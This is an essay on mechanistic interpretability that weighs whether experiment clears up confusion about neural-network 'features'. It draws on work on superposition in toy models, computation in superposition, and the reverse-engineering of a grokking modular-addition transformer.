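# Does experiment dissolve confusion about what happens inside neural networks?

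## The argument and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers can read and overwrite any number in a network, access that no neuroscientist has to a brain. They agree less about what they are looking for, and "feature", one of the field's basic words, has at least four uses and no accepted definition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of sciences without an agreed framework.

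Some researchers are fairly relaxed about unclear concepts because they expect them to become clear with enough experiments, as they would say earlier ones already did. The field is now old enough to check that expectation against its record.

### Inside a network

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In training, a program feeds the network examples and nudges the weights until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the resulting procedure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

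A single unit is a neuron, and the number it outputs on a given input is its activation. The list of numbers that a layer outputs is also called an activation. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activation is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mix of neurons, such as two parts of neuron 12 to one part of neuron 700. To measure how strongly an activation *a* points along a direction *v*, a researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Directions matter because a network may hold a piece of information in a mix of neurons, with no single neuron devoted to it.

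Some neurons seem devoted to one thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. When a researcher turns it up or down, the model's output moves towards or away from blue things. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated properties and are called polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the idea to the neuroscience of the 1960s and, for artificial networks, to Geoffrey Hinton's remarks in the early 1980s, though the modern discussion grew out of people finding such neurons inside networks. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

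Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text, the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as it stands, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer *L* is therefore a plain sum:

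stream after layer *L* = encoding of the input + everything that layers 1 to *L* have added

Two kinds of component make these additions. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, it assigns a weight to every position it can draw on and brings over a mixture in those proportions. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is an ordinary block of neurons that works on each position separately. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove or overwrite one of them, which is called ablation, and see how the output changes.

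A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the aim of circuit analysis is to find the smallest subnetwork responsible for a particular behaviour.

### A missing fact and an unclear question

People are conceptually confused when they don't know what a question means, or what would count as its answer. Suppose someone asks how many books a friend owns. If nobody has counted, the answer is a missing fact, and counting will supply it. But if the friend owns two copies of one novel, and a trilogy in a single binding, counting again won't help, because the question has no definite meaning until somebody decides what counts as a book.

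Someone who asks "What does this neuron detect?" is usually missing a fact. To find it, a researcher runs many texts through the network, notes which ones raise the neuron's activation, then changes the activation by hand to see whether the output changes as expected. The question "What is a feature?" can't be answered this way. The researcher could collect activations for a year and still not know whether a pattern in them was a feature, because the activations don't determine what counts as one.

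The line between the two is not always sharp, and much of the optimistic view's appeal comes from cases near it. Asking what a neuron detects assumes that it detects one thing. Experiments showed that this is false for many neurons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have established that by analyzing the word "detect". But the discovery of these polysemantic neurons only exposed a confusion and ruled out one candidate for the right unit; it did not identify the right one.

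### What people mean by "feature"

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish four uses of "feature" in mechanistic interpretability. One depends on the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent.

| A feature is | How a researcher finds one | Where the trouble lies |
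|---|---|---|
| a neuron | look for the inputs that raise its activation | many neurons respond to several unrelated properties |
| a direction in activation space | find a direction that tracks some property across many inputs | some networks hold some information in forms that no single direction captures |
| a latent in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | train the autoencoder and inspect the entries | the entries vary with the dictionary's size and with the training data |
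| a node in a circuit | ablate parts and keep those on which the behaviour depends | the finding holds for the ablation and the prompts that the researcher happened to use |

Joshi and colleagues say the dictionary use of "feature" is currently dominant, and they attribute the variety of uses to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis" rather than to careless wording. Recent papers show this variety. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts the dictionary use. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats a feature as the fundamental unit of a network's representations and adds that each would ideally have its own neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) treats features as properties that a human can interpret and that the model's activations encode, which matches none of the four uses.

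That last use places features in the input rather than in the network. Philosophers have a standard distinction between the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal thing that carries the information, and its *content*, which is whatever the information is about, such as a curve, a dog's snout or the Golden Gate Bridge. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the subject, shows that two of the field's founding papers use "feature" in both senses. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 of features that weights connect, which must be vehicles, and also of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which must be contents. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word to mean contents, but occasionally to mean directions or neurons.

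Choosing different words would clear up much of this, and some researchers have done so. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review by researchers from many laboratories, explain that writers often call a dictionary entry a "latent" because "feature" refers to too many things. But new words do not settle the deeper question of whether any of these units is the one the network computes with. A reader's comment under the post on representation describes a harder split than the one between vehicle and content. Some researchers identify features by statistical patterns in the activations, others by their effect on the whole computation, and the two procedures may not pick out the same things. Bushnaq makes a related point in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

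Loose and strict general definitions of a feature run into the same difficulty. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace (a direction, or several directions taken together) and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question, so even a direction chosen at random is a feature. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and is causally relevant to it. They caution that a structure meeting these requirements may be only one of several that the network has for the same concept. An older working definition, which *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?* attributes to Chris Olah's team at the AI company Anthropic, is "Something a large enough neural network would dedicate a neuron to". The questioner objects, fairly it seems, that this only raises the question of what such a network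 would dedicate a neuron to.

The number of features in a layer depends on what counts as a feature, and nobody has the authority to decide that. If features are neurons, the layer has exactly as many features as neurons. If they are latents, the number depends on the dictionary size the experimenter chose.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the optimistic view is a short inductive argument:

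1. Past confusions about the insides of neural networks yielded to experiment.
2. The confusions that remain are of the same kind.
3. So more experiment will resolve them.

This argument is a reconstruction. Researchers tend to assert parts of it in passing, and possibly nobody has defended the whole in print. The nearest thing to a defence is probably *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post presented as its author's personal opinion, not the position of OpenAI's interpretability team. It concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, and says of its proposed measures of progress: "None of these criteria are watertight, but this isn't the bottleneck". According to the post, researchers will find flaws in the measures as they work and replace them, which is normal in a healthy field. It gives the example of research on AI capabilities, which moved very fast although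 nobody could define artificial general intelligence.

A field can advance without clear concepts, but it doesn't follow that advancing will make them clear, as the argument requires. Sharkey and colleagues accept that "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful", but are among those who come closest to denying that progress will clarify them. After considerable effort on sparse autoencoders and related methods, they write, the field needs "improved conceptual clarity beyond the idea of superposition" to get further. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly describes the limits of experiment. It favours constant empirical feedback on measurable proxy tasks, but describes about six months in which work on sparse autoencoders taught the interpretability team little "either way" about whether they could make any activation interpretable.

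Williams and colleagues in effect object to the second premise. They say people often frame the division of a network into parts as "a purely empirical task", when unnoticed assumptions about what makes a good explanation may be shaping the work. They worry most about the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. If it doesn't, the sensitivity of latents to dictionary size is not a defect that better experiments could remove, and researchers should choose between decompositions based on their goals, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

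None of this defends armchair philosophy, which Williams and colleagues themselves allow may be a non-starter for interpretability. They point to philosophers who have tried to replicate the experiments they criticise. Some philosophers also call for more experiment. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* urges AI researchers to adopt the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences. The question is whether clarity comes from the experiments or from the ideas that people bring to them.

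One of Williams and colleagues' own cases shows how hard it can be to divide the credit between philosophy and experiment. Early tests of self-knowledge in language models measured only whether the models' reports about themselves were accurate. Philosophers replied that a model could give accurate reports without any access to its own states, by inferring them from what it had learned about similar systems. One of these philosophers, Long, proposed tests that would control for this. A later experiment, which grew out of those proposals, checked whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. The philosophers' distinction clearly came before this decisive experiment, but it came after cruder experiments that had given them something to criticise. Williams and colleagues were also looking for examples of philosophy's usefulness, so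 how often they found them is weak evidence of how often philosophy helps.

The word "more" in the conclusion also needs care, because more evidence of the same type may not settle a question. Joshi and colleagues discuss underdetermination, where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Their example is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property off activations. A probe's 95% accuracy in identifying positive and negative sentiment does not show that it has found *the* sentiment direction, because many other directions may score about as well. In such a situation, they write, "No amount of data can uniquely determine which explanation is correct". Part of their remedy is further evidence of a different type, such as interventions on the network or tests on unfamiliar inputs. They compare two iron filings, only one of them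 magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them, however often, does not distinguish them, but testing them with a magnet does.

So the conclusion is much more plausible if "more experiment" includes new kinds of experiment. But then somebody has to think of the magnet, and the argument is incomplete without an account of where that idea comes from. The second premise is also awkward, because to say that a remaining confusion is of the same kind as an earlier one, it helps to know what the confusion is, and people who knew that would already be some way towards resolving it.

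The first premise is easier to check, because it is about history. Four questions bear on whether a given case supports it.

1. *What was unclear beforehand?* If researchers understood the question and merely lacked a measurement, the case is one of ignorance and does nothing for the argument.
2. *Did the deciding idea come before the experiments or out of them?* An experiment can confirm a clarification that somebody had already worked out on paper, which is valuable but is not what the premise claims.
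3. *What experiment decided the matter, and at what scale?* Where a few runs on a tiny network were enough, the case gives little reason to expect much from sheer quantity.
4. *Did the result carry over to large models?* A good deal of the clearest work uses toy models, small networks that researchers train on artificial tasks whose structure they know. An experimenter who has built the task often has ground truth, an independently known right answer against which to check an explanation. For a large language model there is usually nothing of the sort.

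## Superposition in toy models

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, are a standard example of a puzzle that experiment is supposed to have solved. Researchers had some reason to expect one property per neuron, because many early neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to a single recognisable pattern, such as a curve. But other neurons in InceptionV1 respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that single-property neurons seemed rare in large language models.

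Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars. It may detect something unnoticed that the two have in common, or the network may keep cats and cars perfectly separate, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, gives a simple example of the second case. Two features lie at right angles, each along the axis of one neuron. If both directions turn by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't interfere with each other and no information is lost.

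That explanation works well for the residual stream, where individual neurons have no special role. It works less well for an MLP, because each neuron's output goes separately through a function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. This favors features that line up with neurons, so neurons that remain polysemantic need further explanation.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. The same neuron can respond to both cats and cars, and the activations of other neurons can show which one is present. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored along these directions overlap slightly, but they interfere little as long as few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues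 knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown a network storing features this way.

### A network with too few dimensions

To find out whether networks can do it, Elhage and colleagues trained small ones on artificial data. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, and they call each number a feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

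h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

*W* is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Column *Wᵢ* is the direction that stands for feature *i* in the hidden layer, and if its length is close to zero, the network has dropped that feature. *Wᵀ* is the same table turned on its side. It reads each feature back by measuring how strongly *h* points along that feature's direction. The list *b* holds one constant, or bias, for each output. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance *Iᵢ* that the experimenters assign to each feature:

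L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Suppose only feature *i* is active. The output for another feature *j* should then be zero, but before the ReLU it is (*Wⱼ · Wᵢ*)*xᵢ* + *bⱼ*. If *Wᵢ* and *Wⱼ* are at right angles and the bias is zero, there is no error. If they point partly the same way, some of feature *i* leaks into the output for *j*, which is called interference. If they point partly in opposite directions, the leak is negative and the ReLU erases it, leaving no error. A slightly negative bias will erase small positive leaks too. Without the ReLU, the leaks remain, and the model never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

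The trained networks behaved accordingly. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next, a network trained on dense inputs gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. Networks trained on sparser inputs stored more features. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features at right angles when every feature was always active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

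### The smallest case

A few lines of arithmetic show the trade-off for two features and one dimension. Suppose both features have an importance of 1, and each is active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, independently of the other. When a feature is active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The network can store the two features as an opposed pair, *W* = [1, −1], with zero biases. The hidden number is then *x₁* − *x₂*, and the outputs are ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) and ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the total squared error across the two outputs averages 1/3. Both features are active with probability *p*², so the expected squared error is *p*²/3.

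Alternatively, the network can store the first feature perfectly, with *W* = [1, 0], and always output the second feature's mean, *p*/2. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, which is its mean square, *p*/3, minus its squared mean, *p*²/4.

The pair is the better choice when *p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which simplifies to *p* < 4/7.

| Probability *p* that a feature is active | Cost of the opposed pair | Cost of keeping one feature |
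|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

When features are rare, the pair produces far less error, about 99 times less at *p* = 0.01, because it fails only when both features occur at once. This advantage depends on the ReLU. A linear formula reading the pair back can recover at most half the variance of each feature, as Shi and colleagues show for a version in which features are either on or off. Losing half the variance of two features produces the same total error as losing all of one, so the pair would have no advantage. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear probe need not mean the information is absent.

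The two loss curves cross at an angle, so the better arrangement changes abruptly at 4/7. This is roughly what Elhage and colleagues mean by a phase change. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of activity from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. The results fell into regions where the network dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension. A calculation comparing the losses of three fixed sets of weights predicted similar regions.

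The calculation leaves out some options. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly, ignoring biases. He found another arrangement, for dense features that are both important, in which the two weights are about equal and the network confuses the features. With equal importance, the loss is again *p*/3 − *p*²/4, so the 4/7 doesn't change. But trained networks can also adjust their weights and biases continuously, and McGrath's solution shows that some of the borders on the map are blurry.

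The number 4/7 also depends on the data. For Shi and colleagues' on-or-off features, the threshold is 1/2 if the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, and it would be 1/3 if the network output the mean. In all these cases, superposition still lowers the loss when features are sparse enough.

### Fractions of a dimension

Larger toy models turned out to be surprisingly orderly. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of stored features, and expected the ratio to fall smoothly as sparsity rose. Instead it lingered at 1 and at 1/2. To investigate, they defined the share of a dimension that an individual feature gets:

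Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's direction, which is about 1 if the network has stored the feature. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of every feature, including *i* itself, onto that direction (*Ŵᵢ* is *Wᵢ* scaled to length 1). A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1, and a member of an opposed pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, each of the other two contributes 1/4, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The trained features clustered at such values: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which is roughly a cube with one face rotated 45 degrees.

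These are close to the solutions of the Thomson problem, which is about how charged particles spread out on a sphere. They are similar because, when only one feature is active at a time and the stored directions all have length 1, minimising the loss amounts to spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible.

This is probably the best evidence in the episode for the optimistic view of experiment, because a strange graph led to a useful concept. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Nelson Elhage noticed the unexplained plateaus, and Chris Olah then introduced the definition of a feature's dimensionality. In a later comment, Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley pointed out that this dimensionality nearly coincides with the leverage score, an established measure in numerical linear algebra, when the directions are well spread out. Mathematicians already had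 a very similar concept, but only the experiment showed that it was relevant here.

The shapes may not matter much beyond toy models. Elhage and colleagues thought them in some ways "too elegant to be true" and expected them to be partly a quirk of the setup. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), Guo, Liu and Gore associate such shapes with small numbers of dimensions and active features. They trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the others, although all the features were statistically identical. The stored fraction rose continuously with width until it reached 100%. The width needed to store every feature grows roughly as *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the number of features and *E* is the average number active at a time. A large network therefore need not jump from storing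 few features to storing all of them. This is compatible with the abrupt changes reported in 2022, which concern what happens to a single feature as its sparsity or importance varies.

### What the toy model left open

Strictly, the model described so far has no polysemantic neurons to explain, because its hidden layer has no ReLU. An experimenter can rotate the hidden activations, adjust the weights to match and get exactly the same outputs. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with 10 features and 5 neurons. Small networks are hard to optimise, so they trained 1,000 for each setting they displayed and showed the best. On dense data, each neuron represented one feature. As the data became sparser, neurons began to represent several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

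The toy models show that polysemantic neurons can arise in ordinary training, without any fault in the network, when sparse features outnumber neurons. The theory also predicts when they should appear. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of the results on the basic model, so the basic finding looks secure. However, Redwood found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

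Still, the result shows one way polysemantic neurons can arise, and the rotated features in Shi and colleagues' example show another. Finding a polysemantic neuron in a real network therefore isn't enough to conclude that the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

A bigger limitation is that the experimenters built the features into the data. They had no ground truth about the features of real networks, so they created a list of numbers and called each entry a feature. The experiment could show how a network stores the features it is given, but not which features a language model has.

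Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". They considered requiring that humans understand the property, but this would exclude, for example, an unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered. They settled for defining a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular and warned against becoming attached to any definition too early.

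In the toy data, sparsity is a reason to prefer the original list of features over others. Replacing two rare features with their sum and their difference describes the same inputs, but each new quantity is active more often than either original feature. The toy model can't show whether there is a single best list for the contents of a language model, because the toy data were designed to have one.

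In another comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda describes a case where choosing the wrong list of features misled researchers. They had trained a transformer on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. A small neural network could read the state of each square from the transformer's activations, but linear probes could not, which counted against the idea that networks represent features as directions. Olah suggested that the transformer might be using different features. Nanda then found that linear probes worked well when they looked for "my colour" and "the opponent's colour", which makes sense because the transformer plays both sides. He could also edit the represented board along these directions and get moves that were legal on the edited board. The failed probes prompted the new description and further probes confirmed it, but somebody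 still had to think of it.

### How much of the idea came first

Elhage and colleagues write that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea", and much of it predates their experiment. In 1990 Paul Smolensky published a method for representing symbolic structures in neural networks, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites. The method turns each pairing of a role and its filler (say, "subject" and "dog") into a pattern of activity and adds the patterns together. A network can read each filler back exactly if the role patterns are independent enough. Otherwise, it also picks up some interference from the other fillers.

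In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published influential work on sparse coding, which describes each input, such as a patch of a photograph, as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The dictionary may have more entries than the input has dimensions. Neuroscientists usually think of biological neurons as the sparse entries. In superposition, the features are the entries to be found and the neurons carry a dense mixture of them, but the mathematics is much the same. Researchers in compressed sensing, a related field, had worked out how many measurements are enough to recover a sparse list, and Guo and colleagues' formula for the width at which all the features fit has the same form as that result.

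Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the idea to language in work published in 2018. Language-processing systems represent each word by a list of numbers, called its embedding. Arora and colleagues proposed that the embedding of a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is a weighted sum of the vectors for its separate meanings. They also suggested that a large set of sparse "atoms of discourse" underlies all the embeddings. Gabriel Goh then explored this idea in other kinds of embedding. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper on finding features in a version of Claude, traces the modern notion of superposition to Arora and Goh, and adds that the notion is arguably just compressed sensing and related mathematics taken seriously for neural networks.

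So the deciding idea came before the experiments. But in 2022 it was still an open question whether training would find such a code without anyone designing it in, and the toy model showed that it could. This took very little computation, and part of the answer could have been worked out with pencil and paper. The experiments also showed when superposition occurs and what geometry it produces and, perhaps most importantly, gave people a common example to argue about. They inspired later attempts to undo superposition in real networks with sparse autoencoders.

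### Superposition in language models

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so testing the theory there requires a stand-in for them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses tokens. A language model's final layer has a direction for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 50,000 directions in at most a few thousand dimensions. If tokens count as features, the model has more features than dimensions, and the remaining question is how it arranges them.

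In their version of the toy model, Liu and colleagues controlled the strength of superposition by changing how training rewards or penalises the lengths of the feature directions. With weak superposition, the rate at which the loss fell as the network got wider depended on how common the various features were. With strong superposition, where every feature has a direction, the loss was inversely proportional to the width *m* for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because overlaps between the directions cause most of the error, and when many directions share *m* dimensions, their squared overlaps average at least about 1/*m*.

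They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The token directions showed strong superposition, with squared overlaps falling roughly as 1/*m*. Excluding the part that no increase in size removes, the loss fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

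The evidence that final layers pack in tokens this way is fairly strong, but the evidence that superposition explains why larger models do better is weaker. Directions chosen at random also have squared overlaps of about 1/*m*, so overlaps of this size are not evidence of a specially learned arrangement. The match with the loss requires the error from the rest of the transformer to shrink at a similar rate, which Liu and colleagues argue for but do not demonstrate. They also cite an earlier model that attributes the same inverse relation with width to noise averaging out. Treating tokens as features also avoids the harder question of what the middle layers represent, where the interesting features presumably are.

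### Storing and computing

Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks can compute on features stored in superposition without first unpacking them. They trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 40 neurons would cover 20 inputs. On sparse data, the networks shared neurons between features and computed approximate absolute values for more features than they had neurons.

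*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gave the two ideas separate names. Representational superposition compresses features that the network has already computed, while computational superposition extracts or computes with more features than there are neurons. Shi and colleagues report results by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit on how the two scale for yes-or-no features. The number of dimensions needed to store such features can grow with only the logarithm of the number of features, but for certain families of tasks, the width needed to compute them grows at least roughly with the square root of that number. A network may therefore be able to store far more features than it can compute.

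Whether training produces computational superposition has been harder to settle. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a task in which a network with 50 neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The trained network did better than one that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest, so it looked like an example. But the paper called the phenomenon "compressed computation" and said that it might be subtly different from computation in superposition.

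*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) confirmed the suspicion. The network's advantage came from an accident of its design rather than from computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. The original network placed its inputs along random directions that overlapped slightly, and also passed them straight to the output. This was equivalent to training on a different target, ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, in which a matrix *M* adds a little of each input to the target outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage vanished for sparse inputs when they removed *M*, and grew, up to a limit, as they increased *M* from zero. When they took a network trained with *M* and continued its training without it, its performance quickly fell back to the level of the simple baseline.

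Experiment quickly corrected a mistake here. But the researchers already had a good idea of what would count as computation in superposition, including a baseline that a network would have to beat, though they did not know why this network beat it.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then got the effect without the accident by removing the direct path to the output and changing the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) One error of 1 is as bad as four errors of 1/2 under a squared loss, and as bad as sixteen under a fourth-power loss. A network that ignores half its inputs makes a few large errors, so the new loss favours spreading the error around. The network still learned 50 functions and ignored 50 when trained with the squared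 loss, but with the fourth power it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than if it had ignored half. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had a similar effect.

The researchers could also explain most of how the network does it. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve combinations. The output weights identify the combination and return the corresponding value, somewhat reduced to limit interference. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto a second input's neurons, the strongest output was the second input's in every pair with combinations of equal size. A description that uses these combinations and three adjustable numbers has a loss only 1.13 times the trained network's. The researchers don't fully understand the remaining differences, such as why the weights within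 a combination vary.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition in a small network. It is weaker evidence about language models, which are not trained with a squared or fourth-power loss. Showing that a layer has fewer neurons than features is also not enough to establish that it computes in superposition. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that several mechanisms are compatible with having fewer neurons than features, and that a layer's average error can be tiny even if it fails on most inputs. The most direct evidence from large models so far still seems to be indirect. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features, which is part of one theoretical scheme for computing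 in superposition.

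## How small networks learn modular addition

A network can get all its training examples right without learning anything that works on new ones, and further training does not usually help. But in 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic and similar tasks and found that accuracy on unseen examples often stayed poor long after training accuracy had reached 100%, then rose sharply. They called this grokking.

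Grokking looked mysterious because training seems to have nothing left to correct once a network gets every training answer right. People asked what happened when test accuracy jumped. Beren Millidge suggested that training wanders at random among the solutions that fit the training data until it lands on one that generalises. Some researchers suspected that grokking was peculiar to transformers, since few tasks showed it, but according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), examples from other kinds of network quickly overturned that idea. Those researchers were only missing a fact, but people who asked about the jump were closer to being confused, because they assumed that the network changed suddenly when its accuracy did.

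### The network and its algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its task was addition modulo 113, or adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It took the two numbers, *a* and *b*, and an equals sign as input, and produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

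There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

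The algorithm they found works like a clock face with 113 positions. It places the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, the frequency. There are three steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using the identities

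   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

   and add up the results for several frequencies.

If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. Any other *c* gives a cosine below 1. The third step is easy for a network because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers that it can store as weights. The second step is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues attributed much of this multiplication to attention. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and in this network both vary with the inputs as sines and cosines do.

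With a single frequency, the right answer wins very narrowly. At *k* = 1, the closest wrong answers are one position away and score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the right answer leads by only 0.0015. Other frequencies don't widen the gap. Because 113 is prime, multiplying by *k* only reshuffles the positions, and some wrong answer always lands next to the right one. But it is a different wrong answer each time, which is why several frequencies help. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five. For 100 + 50, they give these scores:

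| Frequency *k* | Right answer, 37 | 29 and 45 | 21 and 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and 45, but frequency 35 nearly cancels their scores. When all five frequencies are added with equal weight, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 and 53. The right answer scores 2.41 higher than they do, more than 1,500 times its margin at a single frequency. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally. A network could also widen a tiny margin by making its weights enormous, but weight decay discourages that.

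### The evidence for it

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The functions cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's more than 1.4 million output scores.

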